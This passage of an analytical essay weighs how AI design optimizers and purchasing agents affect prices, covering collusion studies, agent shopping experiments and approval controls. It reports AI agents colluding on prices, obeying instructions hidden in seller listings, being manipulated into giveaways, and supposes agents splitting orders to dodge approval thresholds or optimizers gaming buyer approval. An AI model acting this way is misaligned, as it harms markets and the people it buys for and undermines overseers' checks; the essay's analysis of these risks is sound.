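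The worst case has one large user who values every unit at 1 and a crowd of tiny users who value every unit at about a half. If the total capacity is 1, the best outcome gives all of it to the large user, for a value of 1. But once the large user has half, it counts further units at a half, which is also the price, so it stops there. The crowd takes the rest, which is worth a quarter to them, and the total is three quarters. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that users with diminishing returns never lose more than a quarter of the best total value, however many of them there are.

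Identical users lose nothing under this rule, because each gets an equal share whether or not they anticipate the price. The only difference is that ten users who anticipate it pay a tenth less than ten who don't.

If supply can grow, users who hold back also keep it too small. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply* (Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2005) puts the largest possible efficiency loss at about 34 percent. *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2006) finds a limit of one third under a different rule, when suppliers' marginal cost follows a straight line.

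Like Lange's rule, these limits concern the combined gain of everyone in the market rather than any one company's surplus.

### Shadow prices inside a company

A company can also split a single design problem among several small optimizers through dual decomposition. A coordinator posts shadow prices, which are internal prices for the resources the optimizers have to share. Each optimizer solves its own problem at those prices and reports how much it would use. The coordinator then raises the price of anything the optimizers overuse, lowers the price of anything they underuse, and repeats the process. Tibshirani, in *Dual Decomposition*, adds that no price may fall below zero.

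Suppose a company has 100 units of memory under contract and two data centres to design. The marginal value of memory is 100 − q in the first and 80 − q in the second, but the coordinator knows neither formula. After each round, it changes the price by a quarter of the excess order:

new price = old price + 0.25 × (total order − 100)

| Round | Shadow price | First centre orders | Second centre orders | Total | New price |
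|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 140 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 70 | 50 | 120 | 35 |

Each further round halves the remaining error. The price settles at 40, where the first centre orders 60 units and the second orders 40.

The plans from intermediate rounds usually can't be carried out. After two rounds, for example, the centres want 120 units but the company has only 100. Boyd, Xiao and colleagues (2008), in *Notes on Decomposition Methods*, suggest repairing such a plan by cutting each centre's request by half the excess. Here that immediately gives the best split, 60 and 40, because the two centres' marginal values fall equally fast. In most problems, the repaired plan is workable but not quite the best.

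Every round also sets an upper limit on the value of any plan. At a price of 30, the optimizers' scores limit the memory's total value to 6,700. The repaired plan is worth 6,600, so the coordinator could stop there, knowing that the plan is within 100 of the best possible.

The size of the price steps matters as much as it did when a single optimizer replanned at each new price. If the coordinator changed the price by the full excess, the price would alternate between 20 and 60 forever. With ten centres of each kind and ten times the memory, even the step of 0.25 is too large, because twenty optimizers now respond to every change and each round would multiply the error by four. The coordinator therefore needs a rough estimate of the optimizers' combined response.

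Boyd and colleagues also describe a version in which the coordinator allocates quantities. It might start by giving each centre 50 units of memory and asking what one more would be worth. The first centre reports a value of 50 and the second 30, so the coordinator moves some memory from the second to the first and asks again. Every plan stays within the limit, and the optimizers never see a price for memory.

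The coordinator doesn't need a market model as long as the stock is fixed, because the shadow price depends only on what the memory is worth in each design. When the company buys from outside, the coordinator can either pass on the market price or charge the small optimizers more. In the straight-line example, passing on the market price leads them to buy 66.7 units in total. If the coordinator charges them 150 while the company pays 125, they buy 50, and the company gets the price-maker's full surplus of 2,500. To set the extra 25, the coordinator has to know how steeply the supply curve rises, so it needs the market model that the optimizers lack.

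### Designs that can't be divided

Shadow prices work well if a slightly higher price makes each optimizer order slightly less, but many design choices are all or nothing. Suppose each data centre can have either a memory-heavy design, which takes 10 units of memory and adds 100 in value, or a light one, which takes none and adds nothing. The company has 5 units per centre. The optimizers all choose the heavy design at any price below 10 per unit and the light one at any price above 10.

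| Data centres | Memory | Value of the best real plan | Value if designs could be divided | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 100 | 150 | 33% |
| 11 | 55 | 500 | 550 | 9% |
| 101 | 505 | 5,000 | 5,050 | 1% |

The gap is always 50 because 5 units of memory are left over, but it matters less as the total grows. The refineries in Papageorgiou and colleagues' work followed a similar pattern, with a shortfall of $175 for two refineries and none for four.

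The general explanation is the Shapley–Folkman lemma. Shapley and Folkman worked it out in private correspondence, and Starr published it in 1969, according to *An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem* (2017). Suppose many optimizers share m limits, such as memory, power and floor space. If optimizers could choose mixtures of designs, some best plan would give a mixture to at most m + 1 of them and a single real design to each of the others. Only those few mixtures need rounding, so the error per optimizer shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of optimizers, as Dey and Xu explain in *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems* (2026). Engineers have used the lemma to schedule power plants, according to *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints* (2014).

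Dey and Xu also prove a stronger result for problems with smooth costs, where the whole gap goes to zero as the number of optimizers grows, rather than staying constant while the total grows. This result does not cover a choice between two cooling loops and four, because that choice is not smooth.

The lemma is less helpful for a single building. If ten small optimizers share thirty limits on heat, power, space and network connections, all ten may need rounding, and the lemma guarantees nothing. The lemma also doesn't provide the plan. *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman* (2024) points out that the classic bound on the gap proves a good solution exists without showing how to construct it.

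In the example with 101 centres, the right shadow price is 10, and exactly 50 centres should choose the heavy design. At that price every centre is indifferent, so identical optimizers that break ties the same way will together order either 1,010 units or none. Because the price alone can't separate them, someone has to tell 50 of them to choose the heavy design.

### How many batteries are enough?

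Grid batteries buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. A large one can earn more by selling less than it could, which keeps the evening price high. In *Battery Operations in Electricity Markets*, Anunrojwong, Balseiro and colleagues (2024) modelled how much this costs the whole system. They divide the savings in generation cost from centrally run batteries by the savings from batteries that maximize their own profit. A ratio of 1 means that both save the same amount.

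With one profit-seeking battery, the ratio lies between 9/8 and 4/3, so the battery delivers between 75 and 89 percent of the possible savings. With n equal batteries in competition, the ratio is at most

1 + 1/(n(n + 2))

For two batteries this is 1 + 1/8, or 1.125, so they deliver at least 89 percent of the possible savings. For ten it is 1 + 1/120, or about 1.008, and they deliver at least 99 percent. The waste is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of batteries, as in the market of Rustichini and colleagues.

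Anunrojwong and colleagues also fitted the model to prices and demand from 2024. The ratio was 1.177 in California and 1.267 in Texas with a single battery, and fell to 1.008 and 1.019 with five competing batteries. These simulated results depend on the model being right about how owners behave, but the ratios barely changed when the supply curves were nonlinear.

Competition depends on how many independent owners can reach the same customers. Ten batteries that one company runs for its total profit count as one competitor. If one owner has most of the capacity, competition is weaker than it would be among the same number of equal-sized owners. Congested power lines also divide the grid into small local markets, so a battery that is tiny compared with the whole state may be large in its own area. At noon on 27 May 2024, the basic price in California was about $4 per megawatt-hour, while congestion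 prices in some areas reached $120.

An optimizer that is too small to affect prices in an average month could still affect them for a few hours during a shortage. In March 2023, after a power plant failure in Australia, offers from a 100-megawatt battery rose from the lowest permitted price to as much as $15,000 per megawatt-hour and set the market price.

Banning one visible tactic may not help. A profit-seeking battery in the model also moves some of its sales from the day-ahead market to the real-time market. When Anunrojwong and colleagues tried a rule that stops this shift, the batteries sold less overall, which raised the cost of generation.

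Even a battery operator with no market power has to forecast prices, because energy sold now can't be sold later. Qin, Lestas and Xu (2024), in *Economic Capacity Withholding Bounds of Competitive Energy Storage Bidders*, show that such an operator may reasonably ask for far more than the battery's physical costs when future prices are uncertain. An inspector therefore can't easily tell from a high offer whether the bidder is a cautious price-taker or a price-maker. Small design optimizers that decide when to buy would raise the same difficulty.

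### Copies add up

The main objection to splitting is that many small orders add up when the buyers react alike, the same problem that copied designs raised for caps. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, use the fact that identical consumers who all see the same price have the same total demand as one large consumer. Sellers therefore face the same demand from a hundred copies of a price-taking optimizer as from one large price-taking optimizer.

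Fujii and Takahashi (2020), in *Strong Convergence to the Mean-Field Limit of A Finite Agent Equilibrium*, studied a securities market where some news reaches every firm and other news affects only one. As the number of firms grows, news that affects only one firm stops affecting the price, while shared news still does. Copies of one optimizer share almost everything, including the price list, the search method and any mistakes in either, so adding more copies would cancel out little.

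Britain's batteries show how a group can affect a price even when none of its members does. Dalton and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Decarbonising price formation*, examined the market that the grid operator uses to correct last-minute imbalances. For 50,684 half-hour periods from 2023 to 2025, they identified the unit that set the price, which is the one whose offer was the last the operator needed. At the start of 2023, batteries set the price in 0.8 percent of cases when there was too much power and 3.2 percent when there was too little. By the end of 2025, the figures were 36.2 and 26.9 percent.

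No single battery was responsible. The number of batteries that set the price at some point rose from 65 to 137, while the share of the five most frequent price-setters fell from 34 to 14 percent. Dalton and O'Sullivan conclude that individual batteries still look like price-takers, but that the fleet now helps form the price. They argue that this case fits neither of economists' two categories.

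A battery can set the price without pushing it up. By 2025, the batteries were about £10 per megawatt-hour cheaper than what the operator would have used instead, and they were under-represented in the most expensive periods. The study therefore doesn't show that the fleet did any harm, but it does show that a battery owner who forecasts prices without counting the other batteries will get them wrong, even though that owner's own effect is too small to matter.

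### When every copy replans at once

A group of price-takers can also make prices swing. In the model of Roozbehani and colleagues, households see the current electricity price and adjust their use, which changes the next price. The market may become unstable once demand responds more strongly to price, in percentage terms, than supply does. In the straight-line model, r is the ratio of demand's response to supply's, and replanning at each new price fails to settle when r is 1 or more.

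Splitting leaves this ratio unchanged for the group. Dividing the optimizer from the earlier case with b = 1.2, where the swings keep growing, into a hundred copies gives each copy an r of 0.012. Each would lose only 0.014 percent of its surplus by ignoring its own effect on the market, so none has any reason to account for that effect. Together they still end up alternating between 100 units and none.

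Electric cars pose a similar problem in Britain. If a cheap night rate starts at midnight, a million 7-kilowatt chargers could switch on in the same second and add 7 gigawatts of demand. The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 therefore require new home and workplace chargers to wait a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before changing how much power they draw. Demand then rises by about 0.7 gigawatts a minute. Owners can cancel the delay.

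Optimizers could stagger their decisions in the same way. If a random tenth of them replan each time the price changes, while the rest keep their old plans, the process settles whenever r is below 19. But staggering only reduces the swings. The chargers, for example, still draw 7 gigawatts after ten minutes. Staggering also works only if the optimizers can still revise their plans.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

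Splitting also fails if the parts learn to cooperate against the other side of the market. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020), simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate. Each one tried prices, saw the profits and repeated what worked, typically over hundreds of thousands of rounds.

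Two such programs ended up with about 85 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over normal competition. When one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. That pattern makes a cartel stable because cheating becomes unprofitable. The share of extra profit fell to 64 percent with three programs and 56 percent with four.

Language models do not need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pricing agents based on GPT-4 soon charged more than the competitive price, and small differences in the wording of their instructions affected how much more they charged. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could message one another, and that some models were more likely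 to collude than others.

This is good evidence that a handful of learning programs can keep prices high, but much weaker evidence about hundreds of them. Theory gives a reason to expect the problem to fade as their number grows. Green's *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* shows that a firm in a market with many others is normally too hard to observe for collusion to last, because nobody can tell who cheated. The exception is a market with extraordinarily precise information. Optimizers that share a data feed, or report every order to the same coordinator, could come close to that.

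All these experiments involve sellers, but buyers could do the reverse by holding back orders together. An optimizer that only multiplies quantities by listed prices can't do this because it orders the same amount whatever the others did. The danger comes from optimizers that learn from their profits over many rounds.

Copies of one learned system can act as a single buyer without threats. A developer who trains a hundred copies on the company's combined surplus rewards whatever common rule works best for all of them together. In the straight-line example, that rule is for each copy to order half a unit, for a total of 50, which is what a single price-maker would order. To keep the copies as price-takers, the developer has to score each one at prices it can't influence and accept a lower combined surplus.

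### What the company gives up

Boyd and colleagues warn that splitting a problem can be much slower than solving it in one piece. In the two-centre example, the price starts 20 away from the right answer and takes eight changes to come within 0.1. If each design search takes a day, those eight changes take longer than the seven days that Cisco's server quotes lasted in the summer of 2026.

Some decisions also need to be made together. Suppose liquid cooling would save a company $5 million, but only if the servers change too. Changing either alone would cost an extra $2 million. Separate cooling and server optimizers, each taking the other's current design as given, would both keep the old design. One optimizer in charge of both would find the improvement. Boyd and colleagues describe a way to coordinate linked decisions, in which each optimizer keeps its own version of the shared choice and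 a price on the difference moves the two versions toward agreement. This works best for choices that can change gradually, such as coolant temperature.

A shared part causes a similar problem. If a custom chip costs $20 million to develop and would save $5 million in each of eight data centres, it would save $40 million in total, but no optimizer designing just one data centre would pay for it. Somebody has to notice the opportunity and divide the development cost among the data centres.

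Small orders also miss bulk discounts. With the earlier prices of $10 a part, or $9 for orders of at least 1,000, ten optimizers that each buy 200 parts pay $20,000 in total. A single order for 2,000 parts would cost $18,000. The company can get the discount by letting the optimizers design separately and combining their orders afterwards, but sellers will then treat whoever places the combined order as a large buyer again.

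## Leaving purchases to human buyers

Whoever places a large combined order has to predict how sellers will react and then bargain with them. A company can give that job to people and use the optimizer only for design. The buyers then model the market, and the optimizer receives only the information they send back.

### From parts list to purchase order

The exchange starts with a bill of materials, which lists every part in the design with its quantity, specification and delivery date. A useful bill also lists acceptable substitutes and how much cheaper each must be to justify switching. For example, if a second kind of memory needs extra circuit boards that cost $2 per gigabyte, the buyers should switch only when that memory is more than $2 per gigabyte cheaper. The optimizer can calculate this price difference from the design alone, and the buyers can use it without understanding circuit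 boards.

The buyers ask several sellers for offers, negotiate, and decide whether to order or wait. According to Amazon Business, the team that needs the goods submits a requisition, an internal request that gives the quantity, estimated cost, timing and budget. The purchasing department approves it and issues a purchase order to the seller. If the offers differ from the price list, the buyers send back a revised list and the optimizer runs again.

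Buyers who receive only one design can't do much if it calls for a bad quantity. In the straight-line example, they would have to negotiate a 17 percent discount on the old-price plan's 100 units to match the price-maker's surplus. Ordering 50 units would give them the same surplus with no discount, but they would need a different design to do that.

The optimizer can supply alternatives by running the same search at several invented prices. The buyers then add what they expect each order to cost:

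| Price used in the search | Units of memory | Worth of the memory | Expected bill | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| 125 | 75 | 12,188 | 10,313 | 1,875 |
| 150 | 50 | 8,750 | 6,250 | 2,500 |
| 175 | 25 | 4,688 | 2,813 | 1,875 |

Choosing the 50-unit design gets the buyers everything a price-maker could get. Their forecast doesn't have to be precise, because small errors in quantity cost little.

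A real design has thousands of parts, and even ten prices for each of six materials would give a million combinations. The company would have to limit this method to the one or two materials whose prices its orders are likely to move.

### How much the buyers control

In the strictest version of this arrangement, people approve every order. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, allows this in its software marketplace, where AI agents can now research and buy products. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) quotes AWS vice president Matt Yanchyshyn as saying that customers can have "a human handoff on everything". He would rather they let agents buy some kinds of product without approval, because he thinks speed matters most.

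A company can instead require human approval only for purchases above a threshold. AWS customers can give an agent a budget and set rules for which purchases go to a person. But an agent could get around the threshold by splitting a large order into small ones, as a buyer might to qualify for HPE's price guarantee. A limit on total spending per material would prevent this. Below that limit, software would still be dealing with sellers, so a market model would be useful to it.

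The purchasing department can also give the optimizer only prices, withholding suppliers' names, its reasons, and whether anyone bought the last design. This gives the optimizer the least information about people. However, a price doesn't show that a part will arrive six months late or that the seller has run out. Burke reports that availability mattered so much in 2026 that HPE offered preconfigured servers built around the parts it could get most easily.

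Buyers who may send the optimizer only prices have to express facts such as limited supply as prices. If sellers have only 40 units, at 120 each, the buyers must report a price of 160, because the optimizer will ask for 40 units at that price. To work this out, they need to know how the optimizer responds to prices as well as what the sellers have.

### Decisions that stay with the design

Human purchasing also makes a particular person answerable for the order. Roberts (2026) points out in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that it is still unclear who is liable when an AI agent makes a purchase it shouldn't have.

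The design still largely determines what the company buys and how much. If every design on offer needs 40 percent of the world's memory, the order will raise the price even if a human places it.

An optimizer that ignores sellers can also weaken the buyers' position by accident. Suppose it picks a design that depends on a chip from a single supplier because that design costs 1 percent less than one that can use chips from two. If the chip makes up half the total cost and the supplier later asks for 12 percent more, as Dell did with XTX, the whole design becomes 6 percent more expensive. An experienced buyer might pay the extra 1 percent to keep a second supplier, but has to tell the designers about this preference before the search, perhaps as a rule that every critical part must have two sources.

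### Design rounds and calendar time

Paperwork adds very little to the cost of a large order. *How Efficient Is Your Procurement Process?* (2026), from the benchmarking organisation APQC, puts the cost of processing a purchase order at about $14 to more than $54. At $54 each, 2,000 orders for a data centre would cost $108,000, about 0.02 percent of XTX's $549 million server order. But $54 adds 11 percent to the cost of a $500 part, which is a good reason to exempt small purchases from some of the process.

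Delay is the bigger drawback. APQC's *Cycle time in days to issue a purchase order* reports a median of 2.0 days from requisition to purchase order in a sample of 1,250 companies. Procurify, which sells purchasing software, gives a similar median of 55 hours in *How to Improve Purchase Order Cycle Time*, and under 40 hours for the fastest organisations. Most of these orders were presumably routine, so a difficult negotiation could take much longer.

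Negotiating the price isn't always the slowest part of a purchase. In a June 2026 survey that Shao cites, 39 percent of business software buyers named security reviews as the biggest source of delay after they had chosen a vendor. The compliance company Drata claims that its AI agent reduces weeks of this work to minutes. The agent quotes the passage behind each conclusion so that a person can check it. A company could use AI for these reviews and leave all negotiation to human buyers.

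Slow price updates leave less time for redesign. In the straight-line example, an optimizer that replans at each new price needs six updates to get from 100 units to within one unit of the equilibrium. The table shows how long that takes at different update speeds. The 11-day figure comes from a Walmart trial of automated negotiation, and the three-month figure comes from Yanchyshyn, who says companies can no longer wait that long for new software.

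| Time per price update | Updates in 30 days | Time for six updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 720 | 6 hours |
| 2 days | 15 | 12 days |
| 11 days | 2 | 66 days |
| 3 months | 0 | 18 months |

Prices also change during the wait, and quotes can expire before the customer decides. At the rate DRAM contract prices were changing in early 2026, a price would be 8 percent out of date after 11 days.

Small buyers lose less to these delays, because a single update is enough when r is 0.1. A large buyer can avoid most of the rounds by asking for designs at several prices at once, since the extra searches take computer time instead of weeks.

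### Negotiation by chatbot

Companies make some purchases without negotiating. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues explain in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* that Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers and that about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Hiring enough buyers to negotiate with them would have cost more than it saved.

Walmart therefore tried a chatbot from the software company Pactum. Walmart's human buyers selected the suppliers and created the scenarios, and the chatbot guided each supplier through a script. Walmart invited about 100 suppliers and 89 took part. The chatbot reached an agreement with 64 percent of them, compared with a target of 20 percent, and took an average of 11 days to do so. Walmart saved an average of 1.5 percent on the spending involved and extended its time to pay to an average of 35 days.

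The trial is good evidence that suppliers will negotiate with a chatbot, but weaker evidence that the chatbot bargains well, because many of these suppliers had never faced a human negotiator. Pactum claims a higher average saving, 3 percent, from negotiations with 2,000 suppliers at once, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that the shipping company Maersk saved 7 to 8 percent on $1 billion of annual spending with several kinds of automated negotiation. The article also says that new suppliers often suspect the buyer only wants to push down its existing suppliers' prices.

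In Walmart's trial, people kept the market model and the chatbot followed their plan. A company could use the same method for the many minor parts in a data centre, but a preset plan is less likely to work for memory, where terms vary by customer.

### AI agents as buyers

Some experiments have put AI agents in charge of a whole business. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but it ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let staff talk it into discounts. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius.

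Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. Newer models, better research tools and a rule that Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price largely ended the weeks in which it lost money. Anthropic still gave Claudius no means of payment, so that it always had to ask a person before buying.

A second AI agent acted as chief executive. It refused more than a hundred requests to go easy on customers but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. Neither objected to a deal that fixed the January price of 400 pounds of onions. An employee had to point out that the deal would have broken a 1958 US law against onion futures.

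At The Wall Street Journal, reporters persuaded the agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, has since opened businesses with no human decision-makers, where a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and logistics. The agent in charge of its San Francisco shop received $100,000 and a three-year lease, and soon placed large orders that the shop didn't need, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). These stories come from a few small shops, some with customers trying to cause trouble, so they don't show how often an agent would fail at routine purchasing.

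*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, mostly at Microsoft) reports a more controlled test. It simulated a market in which AI agents represented 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to find a business that met every requirement, ask about prices and pay. When the agents received a list of the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results lowered their performance further. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced customers' gains by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

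The agents also tended to accept the first offer, which won between 60 and 100 percent of the time. A business therefore gained more by answering quickly than by offering a better deal. Some businesses in the simulation invented awards or hid instructions to the agents in their own business descriptions. The stronger models mostly resisted, but some weaker ones sent every payment to the dishonest business. Bansal and colleagues conclude that agents should assist people with high-stakes purchases instead of replacing them. Purchasing departments already address the first-offer problem by opening all bids together after a deadline.

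Those models are now more than a year old, but newer ones still make mistakes. In November 2026 Visa published a test of 22 agents that each made 15 attempts to buy a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. According to Roberts, the agents succeeded about 57 percent of the time, and the best two 82 percent. The task was hard partly because the customers, also played by AI, didn't mention everything they wanted, so the agents had to ask. A bill of materials lists every requirement, so an agent that buys from one should do better.

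*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested something closer to a memory contract. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with one another over a quantity and a payment in 9,840 negotiations, and the buyer had private information about demand. The agents reached an agreement 98.9 percent of the time and, if delay costs nothing, captured 95.4 percent of the possible gain. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and none for the strongest. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval steps that companies normally use, and a simple automatic check on profit would catch these contracts.

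The buyer's share of the gain depended on which company had made the model. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer received an average of 40 percent of the gain with OpenAI's models and 70 percent with Alibaba's. The level of patience set in the agents' instructions affected the split even more. A company that replaces its human buyers with an agent may therefore get a bargaining style it didn't choose.

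Widespread use of such agents could also make market prices a poorer guide for a price-taking optimizer. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), language models traded in an auction where buyers and sellers both make offers. Their prices converged on the competitive equilibrium less well than prices in human markets.

### A record of consent

Existing payment systems are designed for a person to click the "buy" button, so they can't verify that an agent had permission for a particular purchase. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025 to address this. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised.

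Under the AP2 specification, a user who is present sees the final checkout and approves those items at that price. An absent user can instead approve limits in advance, and the agent can then complete any purchase within them. For a design optimizer buying memory, the limits might be 50 units at no more than 125 each.

According to Eco, a user who is present approves the purchase on a screen that the AI agent doesn't control, which makes it harder for the agent to show the user one thing and buy another. Both sides also get receipts they can use in a dispute. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) uses two signed records. One covers the terms of sale, includes the seller's signature and protects the business. The other covers the payment and protects the buyer's money. The card issuer can also see from the payment record that an agent took part and whether the user was present, according to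 AP2's documentation. In May 2026 AP2 joined the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardized passkeys.

A large memory contract wouldn't go through an online checkout, but a company could keep similar records for it. The records would prove that somebody approved the terms, but not that the person understood them or compared them with those for another design.

### Approving without looking

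A buyer who has to approve 400 orders in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and may stop reading them. None of these experiments measured how often buyers do that. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest, because it tested whether people notice a poor deal after an agent has made it.

Agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. In the market whose results counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone for approval. In two parallel markets, Anthropic secretly gave some people its smallest model instead of its best one. Buyers with the better model paid $2.45 less for the same item, about 12 percent of the average price. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of 28 people who had the better model in one of these markets and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

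People can't easily spot a bad price if they have nothing to compare it with. The stakes here were low, and professional buyers with several offers would probably do better. A company can help its buyers by showing them offers that come directly from sellers, along with at least one alternative design. It can also test them by planting faulty orders. If they catch only 15 out of 20, about a quarter of real mistakes may be getting through too.

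If people had fewer purchases to approve, they would have more time for each one. Bill Fitzgerald of Vanta, another compliance software company, expects agents to take over small, frequent purchases but told Shao that deals worth millions will always involve a person. Orders that large are also the most likely to move prices.

### Buyers with their own AI tools

Human buyers may rely on software that contains the market model the company kept out of its optimizer. Revilla and Saenz's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that the most advanced negotiation systems use live inventory, supplier history and market data to close dozens of deals at once. A buyer using such a system may do little more than approve its deals.

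Keeping the two systems apart still has some value, because the negotiation tool can't alter the design and the optimizer can't use the tool's information about people to make a design look better than it is. But if the tool can keep requesting new designs until it finds the one with the best expected deal, the two together form a price-maker with a detailed model of the sellers. A person who chooses among the designs interrupts that process only if they know enough to reject the tool's advice.

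The company could also use different underlying models for the two systems, because Claudius's chief executive performed badly as a check on Claudius. A scripted chatbot like Walmart's is safer because it leaves the strategy to people, but the company would forgo any extra savings from a more capable negotiator.

### Designing for approval

If developers score the optimizer on the orders that buyers accept, it has a reason to learn what buyers like. Suppose one design would save 100 but has a 50 percent chance of approval, while another would save 80 and has a 90 percent chance. The first scores 50 on average and the second 72, so the optimizer learns to prefer the second. It could raise its score further by choosing familiar suppliers, keeping orders just below a threshold or adding a persuasive explanation. A model of what buyers will approve is the kind of human model that worried Kumar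 and Garrabrant most.

Such a model might not need much information. In Project Deal, an agent working from only a short interview bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. That single match is weak evidence, but a company's purchasing records would contain thousands of decisions by the same few buyers.

Developers can remove most of this incentive by scoring each design before any buyer sees it, using only its engineering performance and its cost at the listed prices. Hubinger similarly distinguishes a myopic model, which determines its output by a fixed standard, from one that does so by the consequences. Buyers who reject a design can send back an engineering requirement, such as delivery by March, instead of a failing mark.

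Even then, the optimizer remains under some pressure to win buyers' approval, because managers will tend to keep whichever version produces designs that buyers accept. They could instead compare versions by the cost and performance of finished data centres, but those results take years to arrive.

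## Whether the optimizer learns market response anyway

Selection among versions of an optimizer can favour one that holds back orders to keep prices down, just as it can favour one that pleases the buyers. An optimizer can also pick up a market model from its training data, or start with one because its developers built it on a language model.

### Use, motive and possession

Three conditions are easy to confuse. A market model is useless if predicting the sellers' response wouldn't lower the company's real bill. The optimizer has no incentive to use a market model if doing so wouldn't raise its score. It lacks a market model if nothing inside it represents how prices respond to its orders.

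An economist buying a loaf of bread has a market model but no use for it, because one loaf doesn't move the price. Lange's factory managers had a use for one, but his accounting rule was meant to remove their motive to use it. A program that only multiplies quantities by listed prices has no market model, even if its owner loses millions for lack of one.

| Arrangement | Use for a market model | Motive to act on one |
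|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotes | None for the quoted quantity and period | None within one search, but it can return if the score covers several rounds of quotes |
| Market-share cap | Small if the cap is low and other buyers are flexible | None if the score uses listed prices |
| Splitting | Almost none for each optimizer, though some for the company | None if each optimizer's score uses prices it can't influence |
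| Human purchasing | Passes to the buyers | None if developers score designs at listed prices before buyers see them |

None of the four arrangements prevents the optimizer from having a market model. Its incentive to use one depends mostly on how developers calculate its score, and a company could adopt any of these arrangements and still calculate the score wrongly.

### Predictions that change what they predict

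A plan based on a price can make that price wrong. Machine-learning researchers study this problem as performative prediction, in which a prediction, or a decision based on it, changes the data it came from. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would cause activity that made it invalid. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. On a square graph of outcome against forecast, an unbroken curve from the left side to the right has to touch the diagonal, where outcome and forecast are equal. The refineries that had no workable price did not meet this condition, because their plans jumped from one fuel to another.

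Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020. They write D(θ) for the data that result from a decision θ, and distinguish two solutions:

stable point: θ* has the lowest loss on the data D(θ*)

optimal point: θ* has the lowest loss when each candidate θ is judged on its own data D(θ)

An optimizer reaches a stable point by refitting to the latest prices until its plan stops changing. It can reach an optimal point only by anticipating how each plan would change the prices. In the straight-line model, the stable point is the price-taking equilibrium of 66.7 units at a price of 133.3, and the optimal point is the price-maker's order of 50 units at 125.

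Perdomo and colleagues also proved that repeated refitting settles at a stable point if

(response of the data to the decision × effect of the data on the slope of the loss) ÷ curvature of the loss < 1

For the straight-line buyer, these three quantities are b, 1 and B, so the condition is that r is below 1, as it was for replanning at each new price.

Once the optimizer reaches the equilibrium, each new price list confirms its plan. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. The latest prices don't show that an order of 50 units would have brought the price down to 125. Refitting also requires several attempts. As *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) points out, someone who must choose before the others respond can't deploy a series of models and observe the results. A company building a single data centre is in that position.

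### How much can a buyer steer?

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how much a firm can change the behaviour of the people it deals with:

P = the largest value, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) is the current data about participant u, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f. For a large buyer, the participants could be sellers and the data their prices. Measuring the effect of any one action gives an investigator a lower bound on P, even without knowing how the market works.

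They compare a firm that optimizes on existing data to a price-taker, and prove that such a firm can't lose much by doing so if its power is low:

loss from using existing data ≤ lowest loss with steering + 4LP

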